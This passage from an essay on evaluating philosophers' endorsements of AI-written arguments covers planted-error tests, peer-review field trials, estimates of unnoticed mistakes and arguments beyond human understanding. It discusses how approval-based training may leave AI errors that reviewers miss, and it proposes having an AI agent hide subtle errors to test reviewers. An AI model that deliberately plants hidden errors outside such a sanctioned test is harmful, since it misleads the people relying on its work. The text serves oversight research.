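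Experimenters can make the task more realistic by working with a journal whose referees have agreed to occasional tests. They can also vary what referees learn about genuine submissions. For example, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that randomized whether reviewers saw authors' conflict-of-interest statements. The trial included 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, and took more than three and a half years.

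A philosophy journal could similarly randomize whether referees learn that an author used AI. Nobody knows all the flaws in genuine submissions, so this study would measure only how the information affects recommendations. If an AI label raised approval by a similar amount here and in the planted-error test, the experimenters would have more reason to think that it also narrows the gap in approval between sound and flawed submissions in real refereeing.

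Field studies also have weaknesses. Aczel and colleagues point out that consent is hard to get and that the submissions in a trial may not be typical. Even a perfect study of referees would not cover philosophers who endorse a position after discussing it with colleagues for a year. Experimenters could question these philosophers about particular steps, but they could not randomly assign what the philosophers had read a year earlier.

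### Do planted errors resemble the mistakes AI systems make?

The philosophical mistakes a person plants, such as a stray "only", may differ from the ones an AI system makes. The same doubt applies to tests of AI reviewers. Litvak says it is unknown how his 100 planted errors compare with those in real papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues admit that theirs may not reflect naturally occurring errors.

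Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give two reasons to expect real AI errors to differ from planted ones. They write about AI safety research, but both reasons apply to philosophy. Training that rewards human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for these. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a philosopher who finds most planted errors may still miss most real ones, and the test will make her endorsements look more reliable than they are.

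The experimenters can reduce this problem by collecting real mistakes. They have an AI system write many arguments and pay experts to spend several hours on each. When the experts agree on a mistake, the experimenters put one of the same kind into a new argument. Cooper and colleagues describe a promising example from AI-written criticisms, in which a correct point is followed by text that shows a misunderstanding of it. A philosopher who stops reading after the correct point would miss the mistake.

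Bowkis and colleagues also suggest asking an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research, while reviewers try to find them with another agent's help. In a study of philosophers, an AI system could propose subtle errors for a panel to confirm. These planted errors may differ from accidental ones, but they would not be limited to those a human experimenter could think of.

Neither remedy covers mistakes that the experts themselves don't notice. The experimenters can roughly estimate the number of these by having two teams examine the same arguments separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 real mistakes, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the mistakes that the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of all the mistakes, which suggests a total of 30. The teams found 25 different mistakes between them, so about five remain unnoticed.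 This estimate is probably too low, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to see, and these are the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

### What about arguments that nobody can check?

A future AI system might produce an argument that no philosopher fully understands. Bowkis and colleagues raise this possibility for safety research, where an argument might rely on concepts unfamiliar to people. With such an argument, nobody could confirm that a planted error was an error, or that the original was free of errors.

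One suggested way to study the problem is to use tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Logicians could write difficult arguments about necessity and plant errors that other logicians confirm. Ethicists would then review the arguments. They would be like a philosopher facing an AI system that reasons better than she does, except that the logicians would know the right answers.

The experimenters could repeat the test at several levels of difficulty. Suppose the likelihood ratio of the ethicists' endorsements falls from 4 for easy arguments to 2 for harder ones and 1.1 for the hardest, while they still endorse about half of the arguments at every level. This would be a strong warning against relying on philosophers' endorsements of arguments beyond their understanding. If the ethicists instead refused to endorse what they couldn't follow, their remaining endorsements might still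 be informative, but they would endorse few of the most advanced arguments.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using finished research whose results came out after an AI system's training cutoff. In philosophy, this could mean a recent argument whose author has since conceded a mistake. Such cases are rare, and they include only mistakes that people discovered.

A proof checker such as Lean could confirm any formal part of such an argument, but philosophers would still have to judge the premises and the translation into formal language.

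Even with these measures, a test that uses arguments some people understand can't fully show how philosophers would handle arguments that nobody understands. An ethicist reading about modal logic can learn the subject or ask a logician, and she shares most of the logician's concepts and habits of thought. The gap between a philosopher and a much more capable AI system could differ in kind. A poor result with the ethicists would therefore be a good reason to distrust endorsements of arguments that no expert can check, but a good result would be a much weaker reason to trust them.
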